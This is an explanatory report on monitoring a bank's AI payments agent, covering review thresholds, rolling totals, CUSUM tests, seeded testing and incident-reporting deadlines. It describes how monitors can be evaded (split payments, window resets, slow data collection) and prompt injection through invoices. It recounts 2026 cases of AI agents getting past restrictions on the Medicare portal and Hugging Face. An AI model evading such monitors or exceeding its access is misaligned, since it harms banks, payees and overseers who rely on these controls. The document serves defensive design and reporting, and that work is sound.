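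Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, derive the rule for bank transfers. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is bad, *c* the cost of a review and *L* the loss that the review would prevent. A review costs *c* whether or not the payment is bad. Without one, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. So the bank should review the payment when:

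*p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* ÷ *L*

If a review costs £20, the threshold is 20 ÷ 40,000 = 0.05% for a £40,000 payment and 20 ÷ 400 = 5% for a £400 one. Holding a large payment can therefore make sense even when it is almost certainly legitimate. Höppner and colleagues give the example of a €1,000 transfer with a 10% chance of fraud. Letting it through costs €100 on average, while an investigation might cost €10.

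The rule puts the earlier precision of 0.095% in a different light. If an alert concerns a £40,000 payment, the expected loss is about £38, so a £20 review is worthwhile even though more than 99.9% of such alerts are false. For a £400 payment, the expected loss is only 38 pence. The two costs are equal at about £21,000. The bank could therefore use a low alert threshold for large payments and a much higher one for small payments. (This assumes that the monitor is equally accurate for both, and that small payments are as likely to be bad as large ones.)

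*L* is the preventable loss, which may differ from the payment amount. If reviewers catch 75% of the bad payments they see, reviewing a bad £40,000 payment prevents £30,000 of loss on average, and the threshold rises to 0.067%. For a register edit, *L* includes every later payment the edit could divert. If the supplier receives £20,000 a month and nobody would notice for three months, the preventable loss is £60,000 and the threshold for reviewing the edit is 0.033%.

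#### Turning a score into a probability

As Höppner and colleagues stress, *p* must be a calibrated probability, not just a score that ranks payments by suspicion. A FinHarness score of 0.80, for example, does not mean 80% of such calls are bad. The bank would need to know how often calls with that score are bad, and it will have very few examples.

One way to avoid this is to start from the base rate and update it. An alert multiplies the odds that a call is bad by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. Here, that ratio is 95% ÷ 1% = 95, so an alert raises the probability from 0.001% to about 0.095%. Reviewing a £400 payment would be justified only if the evidence multiplied the odds by more than 5,000.

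The base rate is the weakest part of this calculation. If only one call in a million is bad, the break-even payment rises from £21,000 to about £210,000. The bank should try several plausible base rates and see whether its decision changes. For a £500,000 payment, the decision is the same at both of these rates, so the bank does not need to settle which is right.

#### What the rule leaves out

The basic rule ignores how a mistaken hold harms the person waiting for the money. Höppner and colleagues note that a bank can add a cost for this kind of friction. If delaying a legitimate payment costs *D*, the threshold becomes (*c* + *D*) ÷ (*L* + *D*). With a delay cost of £30, the threshold for a £400 payment rises from 5% to about 11.6%. The bank has to include the payee's costs as well as its own, because a late payment may cost the bank nothing and still leave a small supplier unable to pay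 its staff.

Other harms, such as an agent reading the file of a clerk's neighbour, have no obvious price. Thresholds for customer data are therefore better based on the scope of the task than on a monetary value for privacy, since a low value would imply that nobody need investigate. The bank's legal duties to report unauthorised access also apply regardless of what a review costs.

The rule also considers each payment separately, so an attacker who knows that small payments are rarely reviewed can send many of them.

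### Rolling totals

Suppose the agent may pay up to £1,000 without approval to any supplier that joined the register in the past 30 days. An attacker registers a sham supplier, and the agent sends it ten payments of £900. Each payment is below the cap, and the cost rule would trigger a review only at a probability above 2.2%. All ten pass, and the bank loses £9,000.

A rolling total adds up what the agent has paid the supplier over a recent period. With a limit of £2,000 over seven days, the third payment would bring the total to £2,700, so the bank would hold it, limiting the loss to £1,800.

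The window for totalling payments should run back from the time of each payment. If a £2,000 daily limit reset at midnight, the agent could send £3,600 in 20 minutes by making two payments of £900 at 23:50 and two more at 00:10. An attacker can also wait for a seven-day window to pass, so the bank needs a longer window too, such as 90 days.

An attacker could instead register ten suppliers and send £900 to each. To catch this, the bank needs payment totals across all new suppliers, for each clerk, and for each destination account. These wider totals need higher limits because legitimate payments also add up. If the agent normally sends new suppliers a total of £3,000 a day, a daily limit of £4,000 would often hold legitimate payments.

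The limit can also fail if the agent submits all ten payments in the same second, because each check may show that the agent has paid the supplier nothing so far. The payment system must therefore add each payment to the total before it checks the next one. It should also count payments on hold, or a manager could release several that together exceed the limit.

Banks know a similar trick from money laundering called "structuring", in which criminals split cash deposits to avoid detection. The Dutch Banking Association treats it as a simple risk that fixed rules can often handle, but still advises banks to test whether a rule is enough. For the payments agent, those tests should include amounts split across suppliers, across days and across simultaneous payments.

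### Detecting slow data collection

A fixed limit works less well for data access, because the number of records the agent legitimately reads varies from hour to hour. Suppose it averages 40 supplier records an hour, and somebody starts using it to collect ten more each hour. If the hourly counts follow a Poisson distribution, even normal hours will sometimes reach the new average of 50, so a limit low enough to catch the rise quickly would produce frequent false alarms.

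The cumulative-sum test adds up the excess over many hours. After each hour, with *x* as the number of records read, the bank updates a running sum *S*:

new *S* = the larger of 0 and (old *S* + *x* − *k*)

The monitor raises an alert when the running sum *S* exceeds a limit *h*. The reference value *k* is usually halfway between the normal average and the average that the bank wants to detect, so here *k* is 45. Suppose *h* is 40. In most normal hours the agent reads fewer than 45 records, so the sum keeps falling back towards zero. If the agent starts reading 50 records an hour, the sum grows by 5 each hour. After eight hours it is exactly 40, which does not exceed the limit. In the ninth hour it reaches 45 and the bank gets an alert. By then, the agent has read 90 more records than it normally would.

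In practice the hourly count will vary around 50, but with Poisson variation the average delay is still about nine hours. A limit of 60 records in any single hour would take about 11 hours on average to catch the same rise. If the agent worked around the clock, that limit would also raise a false alarm about every three weeks, while the cumulative-sum test would raise one less than once a year.

*CUSUM Control Charts*, by the statistical software maker JMP, recommends this kind of test for small or gradual shifts. It defines the average run length as the average number of observations before the test raises an alert. The bank wants this to be long when the agent behaves normally and short after a real change.

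The average run length depends heavily on how much normal counts vary. If the standard deviation were twice what the Poisson model predicts, the same test would raise a false alarm about twice a week. Some of the variation comes from workload, since the agent reads more records when more invoices arrive. The bank can remove much of this part by comparing each hour's count with the number of records that hour's invoices would normally require. It should then choose *h* by running the test on its past data.

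A slower collector could still evade the hourly test. If it took only 4 extra records an hour, the average would be 44, below the reference value, so the sum would rarely grow. A second test on daily totals can catch this slower collection. A normal day has 960 records and the collector raises that to 1,056, so the reference value would be 1,008. With a limit of 200, the test raises an alert on the fifth day, after 480 extra records.

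After an investigation, the bank may not be sure it has removed the cause. JMP describes a "head start" for such tests, in which the sum begins above zero. If the hourly test restarts at 20 and the agent is still reading 50 records an hour, the alert comes in the fifth hour instead of the ninth.

### A threshold table for the agent

The bank can collect its limits in one table, with a named owner for each. These levels would suit only the invented agent:

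| Signal | Level | Time window | Action | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt to read a forbidden table | Any | Each call | Refuse and alert | Security team |
| Payment to an unapproved payee | Any | Each payment | Refuse and alert | Payments team |
| Payment to a new supplier without approval | Above £1,000 | Each payment | Hold for a manager | Payments team |
| Total paid to one new supplier | Above £2,000 | Rolling 7 days | Hold further payments to that supplier | Payments team |
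| Total paid to all new suppliers | Above £6,000 | Rolling 24 hours | Hold further payments to new suppliers | Fraud team |
| Estimated probability that a payment is bad | Above £20 ÷ preventable loss | Each payment | Hold for a £20 review | Payments team |
| Cumulative sum of records read | Above 40, with a reference value of 45 | Updated hourly | Investigate, and limit searches to the current invoice | Data protection team |
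| Refused calls linked to one document or clerk | 3 or more | Rolling 1 hour | Hold all runs from that source | Security team |
| Missing monitor results | Any | Each payment | Hold the payment | AI operations team |

The actions restrict a payment, a supplier or a source before they restrict the whole agent. If the problem turns out to be wider, the owner can move the agent to a stricter level of containment.

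Each alert must have an owner who can act when it arrives. A held payment can often wait until morning, but an attempt to read a forbidden table at 3 a.m. needs somebody on call who is authorised to disable the agent's credential. The Dutch Banking Association recommends specifying which teams and individuals are responsible for monitoring, and when and how performance will be checked.

The statistical signals must share one alert budget. Ten signals, each with a false positive rate of 0.0086%, would produce about 43 false alerts a day in total. Precision would fall from 10% to about 1% unless the extra signals detected bad actions that the others missed. Before adding a signal, the bank should check which planted cases it detects that the existing signals miss.

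Alert thresholds that adapt to changes in transaction patterns or staffing are risky for payments by an agent. If the threshold rises when clerks are busy, month-end becomes the best time to attack, and an attacker could create the same opportunity by flooding the clerks with false alerts. The bank should instead let payments wait in the queue or call in more staff. The Dutch Banking Association says adaptive thresholds can help keep alert handling efficient, which may be reasonable for money laundering, since Dutch banks monitor for it after the transactions have happened.

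### Measuring the false positive rate in shadow mode

The 1% false positive rate was an assumption, and the bank has to measure its own. It can do this by first running the monitor in shadow mode, where the monitor scores every call but holds none.

Twenty working days would give 1,000,000 scored calls. The bank can sort them by score and find the threshold that would flag about 0.0086% of the harmless ones, or roughly 85 calls. Chance could change that count by about 20% either way, but the estimate is still accurate enough to plan staffing.

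At a rate of one bad call in 100,000, about ten of the million calls in this period are bad, and a good monitor gives those ten some of the highest scores. If the bank counted them as false alerts, it might raise the threshold to get rid of them. Staff should therefore review every call above the proposed threshold. With 95% detection, that is about 95 calls, and the reviews would cost about £1,900.

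The threshold may also perform worse on new data. *PrefixGuard* (2026) set thresholds to limit false alarms to 10% of successful agent runs, but in one test the rate was 11.2%. In 25 of the 48 experiments, the monitor never raised an alert on any test run. Successful runs had reached the highest risk level so often that the only way to meet the false-alarm limit was to set a threshold no run could exceed. Because a monitor that never raises an alert meets any limit on false alarms, the bank must also check detection at the same threshold.

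*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares several statistical methods for keeping the false alarm rate below a chosen limit, using a model's solutions to mathematical problems. Most kept to the limit. The more complex methods caught more wrong solutions, but much later than the simpler ones. For payments, a bank should prefer the method that catches more bad calls before they run, even if another catches more in total.

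The Dutch Banking Association does not consider a parallel run necessary by default when a bank replaces old monitoring rules with a model. Such a bank has years of investigated alerts to test the model on. A new payments agent has no such history, so the argument does not apply to it.

### Measuring the detection rate with seeded tests

Shadow running provides little information about missed bad calls, because nobody reviews the calls below the threshold. Reviewing a random sample of them would hardly help. In the original example, the monitor misses one bad call every 40 days, among nearly two million calls that raise no alert. If staff reviewed 1,000 of these calls a day at random, they would find a bad one about once every five and a half years.

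The Dutch Banking Association suggests sampling calls that score just below the alert threshold instead, where missed cases are more likely. It cautions that these samples tend to be small and that reviewers often examine them less thoroughly than real alerts. The method also misses bad calls that the monitor scored far below the threshold.

So the bank needs seeded tests, in which staff plant bad cases, such as invoices with changed account numbers, and check whether the monitor flags them. The payment system must block the planted payments, as in the tests of reviewers.

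If the monitor catches all *n* planted cases, the rule of three gives an upper limit for its miss rate of about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. With 300 cases and no misses, the limit is 1%, because a monitor that missed 1% or more of such cases would have at most about a 5% chance (0.99<sup>300</sup>) of catching all 300.

The result applies only to cases like those tested. Three hundred copies of one invoice with different account numbers are close to a single test, and they do not cover split payments or instructions hidden in a document. If the bank divides the 300 tests equally among five kinds of attack and the monitor misses none, the upper limit on the miss rate for each kind is still about 5%. Real attackers will also look for kinds of attack that the bank did not think of.

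When there are misses, the bank needs an ordinary confidence interval. For example, 15 misses in 300 tests give a detection rate of 95%, with a plausible range of about 92% to 97%. The Dutch Banking Association mentions 95% as a possible target where a bank has enough reliable cases, but says the bank should also consider how serious the missed cases are. If a monitor catches 19 bad payments of £400 and misses one of £40,000, its detection rate is 95% but it has stopped only 16% of the money. The bank should report the share of money stopped as well.

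FINOS recommends regularly reviewing whether alert thresholds are still accurate. The bank should also repeat the seeded tests after any change that requires a new baseline, such as a new model version. Some tests should be new each time, or staff may tune the monitor to the old ones.

If no threshold achieves both 95% detection and a manageable number of alerts, the bank could accept more false alerts on large payments, where the cost rule justifies them, and reduce the amount that the agent may pay without approval. For example, lowering the cap for new suppliers from £1,000 to £200 would cut the maximum loss from one undetected payment to such a supplier by 80%.

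## How late unauthorised access was found, and when a bank must report it

In the worked example, the slower test for data collection raised an alert on the fifth day. Some of the AI agents that entered other organisations' systems in 2026 went undetected for weeks or months. The cases with the clearest dates come from tests and research by AI developers, not from banks.

An incident at a bank may never become public, because banks generally report incidents to supervisors in confidence, and a bad payment that staff stop in time causes no loss to announce. A bank without good traces may not know that its agent opened the wrong file. The number of published bank cases is therefore a poor guide to how often such failures happen.

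### The Medicare portal and Hugging Face

In June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files along with public ones. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said that the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company found no evidence the agent reached patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

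In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that the agents reached the company's production database. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 covers the attack. The Medicare dates come mainly from government emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out in order.

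| Stage | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | 11 to 13 July |
| OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | By 12 August | 20 July |
| The system's owner knew | 11 September, on reading an email sent the day before | By 16 July |
| The public knew | 24 September | 16 July, before OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that 84 days passed between access and notice in the Medicare case. OpenAI took up to 55 days to record the incident, and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. Better monitoring could have shortened only the first delay, because OpenAI already knew about the incident during the second.

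The email then went to a mailbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. It sat unread for about 35 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber-security coordinator heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models. Tom's Hardware reports that incidents affecting other organisations go on a "Slow Track", with an initial public notice as soon as possible. An affected organisation may need time to fix a weakness before attackers hear of it, which is a good reason to delay publication but not to delay telling the organisation.

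### Who noticed, and from which records

OpenAI found the Medicare access by reviewing records of its agents' past runs. It began this review after the Hugging Face attack, so without that attack the June access might have stayed hidden longer. Services Australia, which runs the portal, did not notice the access. The government's inquiry will examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

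The portal may have had enough evidence to detect the unauthorised access on the first day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had repeatedly refused the agent's requests. If the portal logged those refusals, counting them by visitor could have raised an alert within the hour. The payments agent's threshold table includes a similar rule, which holds all runs from a source after three refusals in an hour.

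Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely cause. Hugging Face could see that someone had got in, but OpenAI had the records that showed who it was.

Anthropic also found incidents in a later review of more than 141,000 cyber-security test runs. In three runs, its models had entered the systems of real organisations, The Indian Express reports. Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July, and Anadolu Agency reported that the misconfigured tests dated back to April. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs would have raised about 1,400 false alarms, which may help explain why nobody noticed the three incidents at the time.

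Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident. The minister responsible said the institute caught the agents' actions and stopped them quickly. Its own account described some of the activity as "sustained", and without times it is hard to know how quickly the institute acted.

These reviews depended on old traces. A bank that deleted prompts and retrieved passages after 30 days would have lost the full text of a run like the Medicare one before anyone looked for it. Deleting text that early makes sense only if the bank is confident it will find problems within 30 days.

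A retrospective review can also flag activity that turns out to be harmless. Albanese said the agent might have interacted with three other Australian websites. His deputy later confirmed that it had read only public information there, and called the interactions "entirely normal".

### How the tests differ from a bank's systems

The agent that entered the Medicare portal lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI gave the models in the Hugging Face test broader capabilities than normal to measure how well they could hack. Anthropic blamed its incidents on misconfigured test environments. A bank would not normally deploy an agent under any of these conditions, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a payments agent would break into a system.

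The public cases are better evidence about discovery, though a bank's position differs there too. An agent that breaks into an outside system has to get past a barrier, which can leave refused requests or unfamiliar connections in a log. The supplier agent can open the wrong customer's file with permissions it already has, so no request is refused. Its misconduct could therefore leave fewer warning signs than in the public cases and take longer to find.

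OpenAI had only the agent's trace for the Medicare portal, and Services Australia had only the access log. A bank has both records and can compare them every night, which might have reduced a 55-day delay to one day.

### Legal duties to detect

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks since 17 January 2025, whereas Singapore's expectations on monitoring AI do not take effect until October 2028. DORA requires banks to have mechanisms that promptly detect anomalous activity, with several layers of control, defined alert thresholds and automatic alerts to the staff who respond. Although DORA was not written for language models, an agent that can read customer files and make payments is part of the bank's information systems, so a bank would have little reason to exclude it from this monitoring.

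One of DORA's technical standards, Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, requires banks to log when each anomalous activity happened, when they detected it and what type it was. The difference between the first two times is the detection delay. DORA requires banks to detect anomalous activities "promptly" but sets no maximum delay. A supervisor who asks for the log can still see whether the typical delay is one hour or two months.

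A separate EU payment rule, Delegated Regulation 2018/389, requires payment providers to have mechanisms that detect unauthorised or fraudulent payments. The mechanisms must consider, among other things, stolen login details, the amount of each payment, known fraud scenarios and signs of malware. A bank that follows this list could still miss the supplier agent's payment to an overwritten account, which looks normal to fraud software, unless the bank also includes changes its own agents make to account details as a fraud scenario.

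In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another banking regulator issued SR 11-7, the best-known American text on model risk. They asked banks to keep monitoring models in use and to compare their outputs with actual outcomes. They defined a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates. That definition fits a fraud-scoring model much better than an agent that edits a supplier register, so a bank that applied it literally could leave such an agent unmonitored.

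### When the reporting clock starts

Once a bank knows about an incident, it may have only hours to report it:

| Rule | When the clock starts | Time for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU: DORA | The bank classifies the incident as major | 4 hours, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it |
| EU and UK: data protection law | The bank becomes aware of a breach of personal data | 72 hours |
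| UK: operational incidents, from 18 March 2027 | The firm determines that the incident meets a threshold | Generally 24 hours |
| UK: the same rules for payment service providers | The provider detects the incident | 4 hours |
| US: banking regulators' incident rule | The bank determines that a notifiable incident has occurred | 36 hours |

The UK times come from TLT's *FCA and PRA publish final rules on operational incident reporting*. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. TLT's *New operational incident reporting rules for banks and CRR firms* lists data breaches, failures by outside suppliers, cyber-attacks and outages among the incidents covered. Firms will submit a single report, whichever regulators need it, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators final policy on operational incident and third-party reporting*. Banks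 generally provide payment services, so they should plan for the four-hour limit.

None of these clocks runs while nobody at the bank knows about the incident. If a bank took as long as OpenAI did in the Medicare case, the 55 days before discovery would break no reporting deadline, though they might breach the duty to detect promptly. The next 29 days would be nearly ten times the 72 hours that data protection law allows. (This compares speed only, since OpenAI found no personal data in what its agent had read.)

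This creates a bad incentive, because a bank that monitors poorly has fewer incidents to report and fewer deadlines to miss. The duty to detect is meant to correct this, but a supervisor can check whether a bank met a four-hour deadline far more easily than whether it detected an incident "promptly".

#### Which incidents count

Many failures by a payments agent would be too small to report under these rules. Under DORA's classification standard, Delegated Regulation 2024/1772, an incident is major only if it affects critical services. It must also either involve successful, malicious and unauthorised access that may lead to data losses, or meet at least two other thresholds. Those thresholds include costs above €100,000 and effects on more than 10% of the service's clients. One diverted payment of £40,000, or about €46,000, would not reach the cost threshold.

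Repeated incidents can count together if they have the same apparent cause and happen at least twice in six months. Three diverted payments of £40,000 each would then total more than €100,000, but the bank would notice this only if it recorded the cause of each one.

The cause also matters because of the word "malicious". An instruction injected into an invoice comes from an attacker. If an agent overwrites an account number to meet a deadline, there is no attacker, so the incident would probably have to meet two of the other thresholds instead. Investigators may not know in the first few hours whether an attacker was involved. It is safer to treat the incident as malicious until the evidence points elsewhere, because a bank can reclassify a reported incident but cannot undo a missed reporting deadline.

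Data protection law has a much lower threshold for reporting breaches of customer records. A bank must report a personal data breach to the authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, and must also tell the people affected if the risk is high. Unauthorised access to one neighbour's file could be enough if the file showed, for example, that the neighbour was in debt. The American 36-hour rule covers incidents that materially disrupt the bank or are reasonably likely to, so it would not normally apply to one file. Under separate American guidance from 2005, banks should tell their regulator as soon as possible about unauthorised access to sensitive customer information.

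Several of these rules may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and limiting reports to breaches likely to cause a high risk. EU negotiators also reached a provisional deal that month on a new regulation for payment services. A bank should check which versions are in force in the EU and the United States before writing a deadline or definition into its procedures.

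### The FCA's statement on agents

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI*, published on 24 November 2026, sets out what the regulator expects of firms that use agents. Infosecurity Magazine reports that senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks in their area, with effective oversight and suitable arrangements for escalating problems. Firms must also show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have and which controls they need to manage the risks "in real time and in stress situations". They have the same responsibility whether they build the agent or buy it.

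The phrase "real time" matters most for monitoring. A nightly review of traces could not meet the real-time expectation for payments that leave within seconds, but an inline hold could. The phrase is harder to interpret for reading data. A scope check on each query can work in real time, but a running total of records takes hours or days to show slow collection, and it would be unreasonable to reject it for that delay.

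Much of the statement concerns agents that belong to customers. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept payments instructed by agents. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that separate FCA guidance tells consumers they can approve each transaction or let an agent work within preset limits. A bank has the same choice with a supplier agent's mandate.

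The statement relies on existing requirements. Penalties for breaking them include fines, public censure, prosecution and bans on individuals. The FCA also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, technology providers and policymakers.

The FCA gave more practical detail in October, when it published 20 short case studies of good and poor practice. These create no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice* (2026). The FCA found that firms using AI responsibly tend to monitor it continuously and have clearly defined triggers for escalation. The poor practices included failing to adapt monitoring as systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). A bank could easily make this mistake after updating the model behind a payments agent.

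### What counts as a near miss

Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, set out its plan to extend incident reporting in a speech on 19 October. Legal 500 reports that the existing rules on major incidents "will extend" to significant AI failures and near misses, while The Paypers reports that firms' incident reporting "must extend" to them. The first wording suggests a future change, but the second could mean that firms already have this duty.

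The new UK incident form does not settle the question. TLT's *New FCA operational incident reporting rules* says firms still report near misses through the existing channels under Principle 11, which requires them to tell the FCA anything it would reasonably expect to know. That article describes rules from March, seven months before the speech. Until the FCA says more, a bank should probably report a serious near miss under Principle 11 instead of waiting for a form.

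The government is also considering near-miss reporting. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that on 12 October AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including some on serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, told ITPro that there was no timetable and that reporting might apply only to operators of essential services, not to AI companies. The Medicare case gives some support to her second objection, because a reporting duty on the victim alone would have achieved nothing for 84 days.

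Near misses are worth reporting because they reveal weaknesses before anyone loses money, but the term needs a definition that software can apply. Suppose the access and payment systems refuse 0.1% of the payments agent's 50,000 daily calls. Counting every refusal would give the bank 50 near misses a day, mostly caused by outdated permission lists. If a near miss were anything that "could have caused serious harm", two clerks might disagree about the same event, and nobody could search the traces for near misses.

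A workable definition could have four conditions:

- The agent proposed or took an action that broke a written rule or that staff later confirmed was unauthorised.
- A control or a person stopped the action, or staff reversed it before it caused a loss.
- The preventable loss was above a fixed amount, such as £10,000, or the action involved a customer record outside the case.
- The action was not a planted test, and repeated attempts from the same document count once.

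Software can check most of this from the trace, the payment instruction and the list of planted tests. A person then has to confirm only the few events that remain. These invented cases show how the definition would work:

| Event | Near miss? |
|---|---|
| The access system refuses a purchase order from a newly acquired firm | No, because the task required it and the permission list was out of date |
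| The agent changes the builder's account number and proposes a £40,000 payment, which the bank holds | Yes |
| A scope filter removes a stranger's file before the model can read it | Yes, if the search broke a written rule |
| A clerk happens to notice a wrong account number that no control flagged | Yes, if the payment is large enough |

The clerk's discovery is the most worrying of these events because the monitor missed it, and an automated count of near misses would miss it too. The payment screen should therefore include a field for clerks to record why they rejected a payment, with "wrong account" as one of the options.

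The £10,000 limit is arbitrary, and the FCA would have to choose its own if it wanted to compare banks. Even then, a bank with good monitoring would report more near misses than one with poor monitoring. If supervisors treated a high count as a sign of failure, banks would have a reason to stop looking for near misses.

### The first hours after an alert

Suppose the sequence rule for changed bank details holds the builder's £40,000 payment at 09:00 on a Monday. The bank introduced this rule last week. At 09:20, a clerk calls the builder on the old number and learns that the account has not changed.

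The payment is already on hold, so staff next hold every other payment to an account number that the agent has edited. They should also search at once for any such payments that have gone out and ask the receiving banks to freeze the money. This can't wait for a full investigation, because the payee may move the money within minutes.

The bank then revokes the agent's credential and those of any sub-agents. This does not always end open sessions, so staff must close those too. They can use a separate read-only account to check which invoices the agent has already paid, so that nobody pays one twice.

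Staff need to preserve the trace before anyone restarts the agent or clears its memory. They suspend automatic deletion and copy the prompts, retrieved documents, tool results and monitor outputs, along with the versions of the model and its instructions. The invoice matters as much as the log because it may contain the instruction the agent followed.

Staff next use the records of the register and the payment system to list every register edit by the agent and every later payment to the new account numbers. They should not ask the agent what it did. By 11:30 they have found two payments, made before the rule existed, that sent £120,000 to accounts nobody had confirmed. Checking the held payment, which was a near miss, has therefore revealed an actual loss. If the agent had also read customer files, staff would use the database log to count the people affected.

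At 12:30, an investigator finds injected instructions in both suppliers' invoices. The £120,000 is about €140,000, which exceeds DORA's cost threshold, and the instructions suggest malicious access. If the bank then classifies the incident as major, its first DORA report is due by 16:30.

The UK's four-hour limit could expire much sooner. If the alert counts as detection, a payment service provider would have to report by 13:00, half an hour after learning of the injection, or by 13:20 if the telephone call counts instead. The difference is small here, but it could be hours if a statistical alert waits in a queue. A bank cannot treat every alert as a detected incident when its monitor raises 500 false alerts a day, though an alert from a hard limit is rarely false. A bank should record both times and ask its supervisor which one counts.

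A bank can send its first report before it has a full explanation. TLT notes that firms subject to the fuller UK reporting requirements must send updates when there is a significant change, and a final report within 30 working days of resolving the incident. DORA requires an interim report within 72 hours of the first report and a final report within a month of the latest interim report. If a bank reports two unauthorised payments and later finds that there were five, it can correct the number in an update. It should also keep the original report and the time it was sent, so that reviewers can tell what staff knew then from what they learned later.

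The bank should tell the model's supplier too, because other customers may have the same problem. The supplier may also warn the bank. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. A bank needs a contact address that somebody monitors day and night, and a contract that sets a deadline for the supplier to send such warnings.
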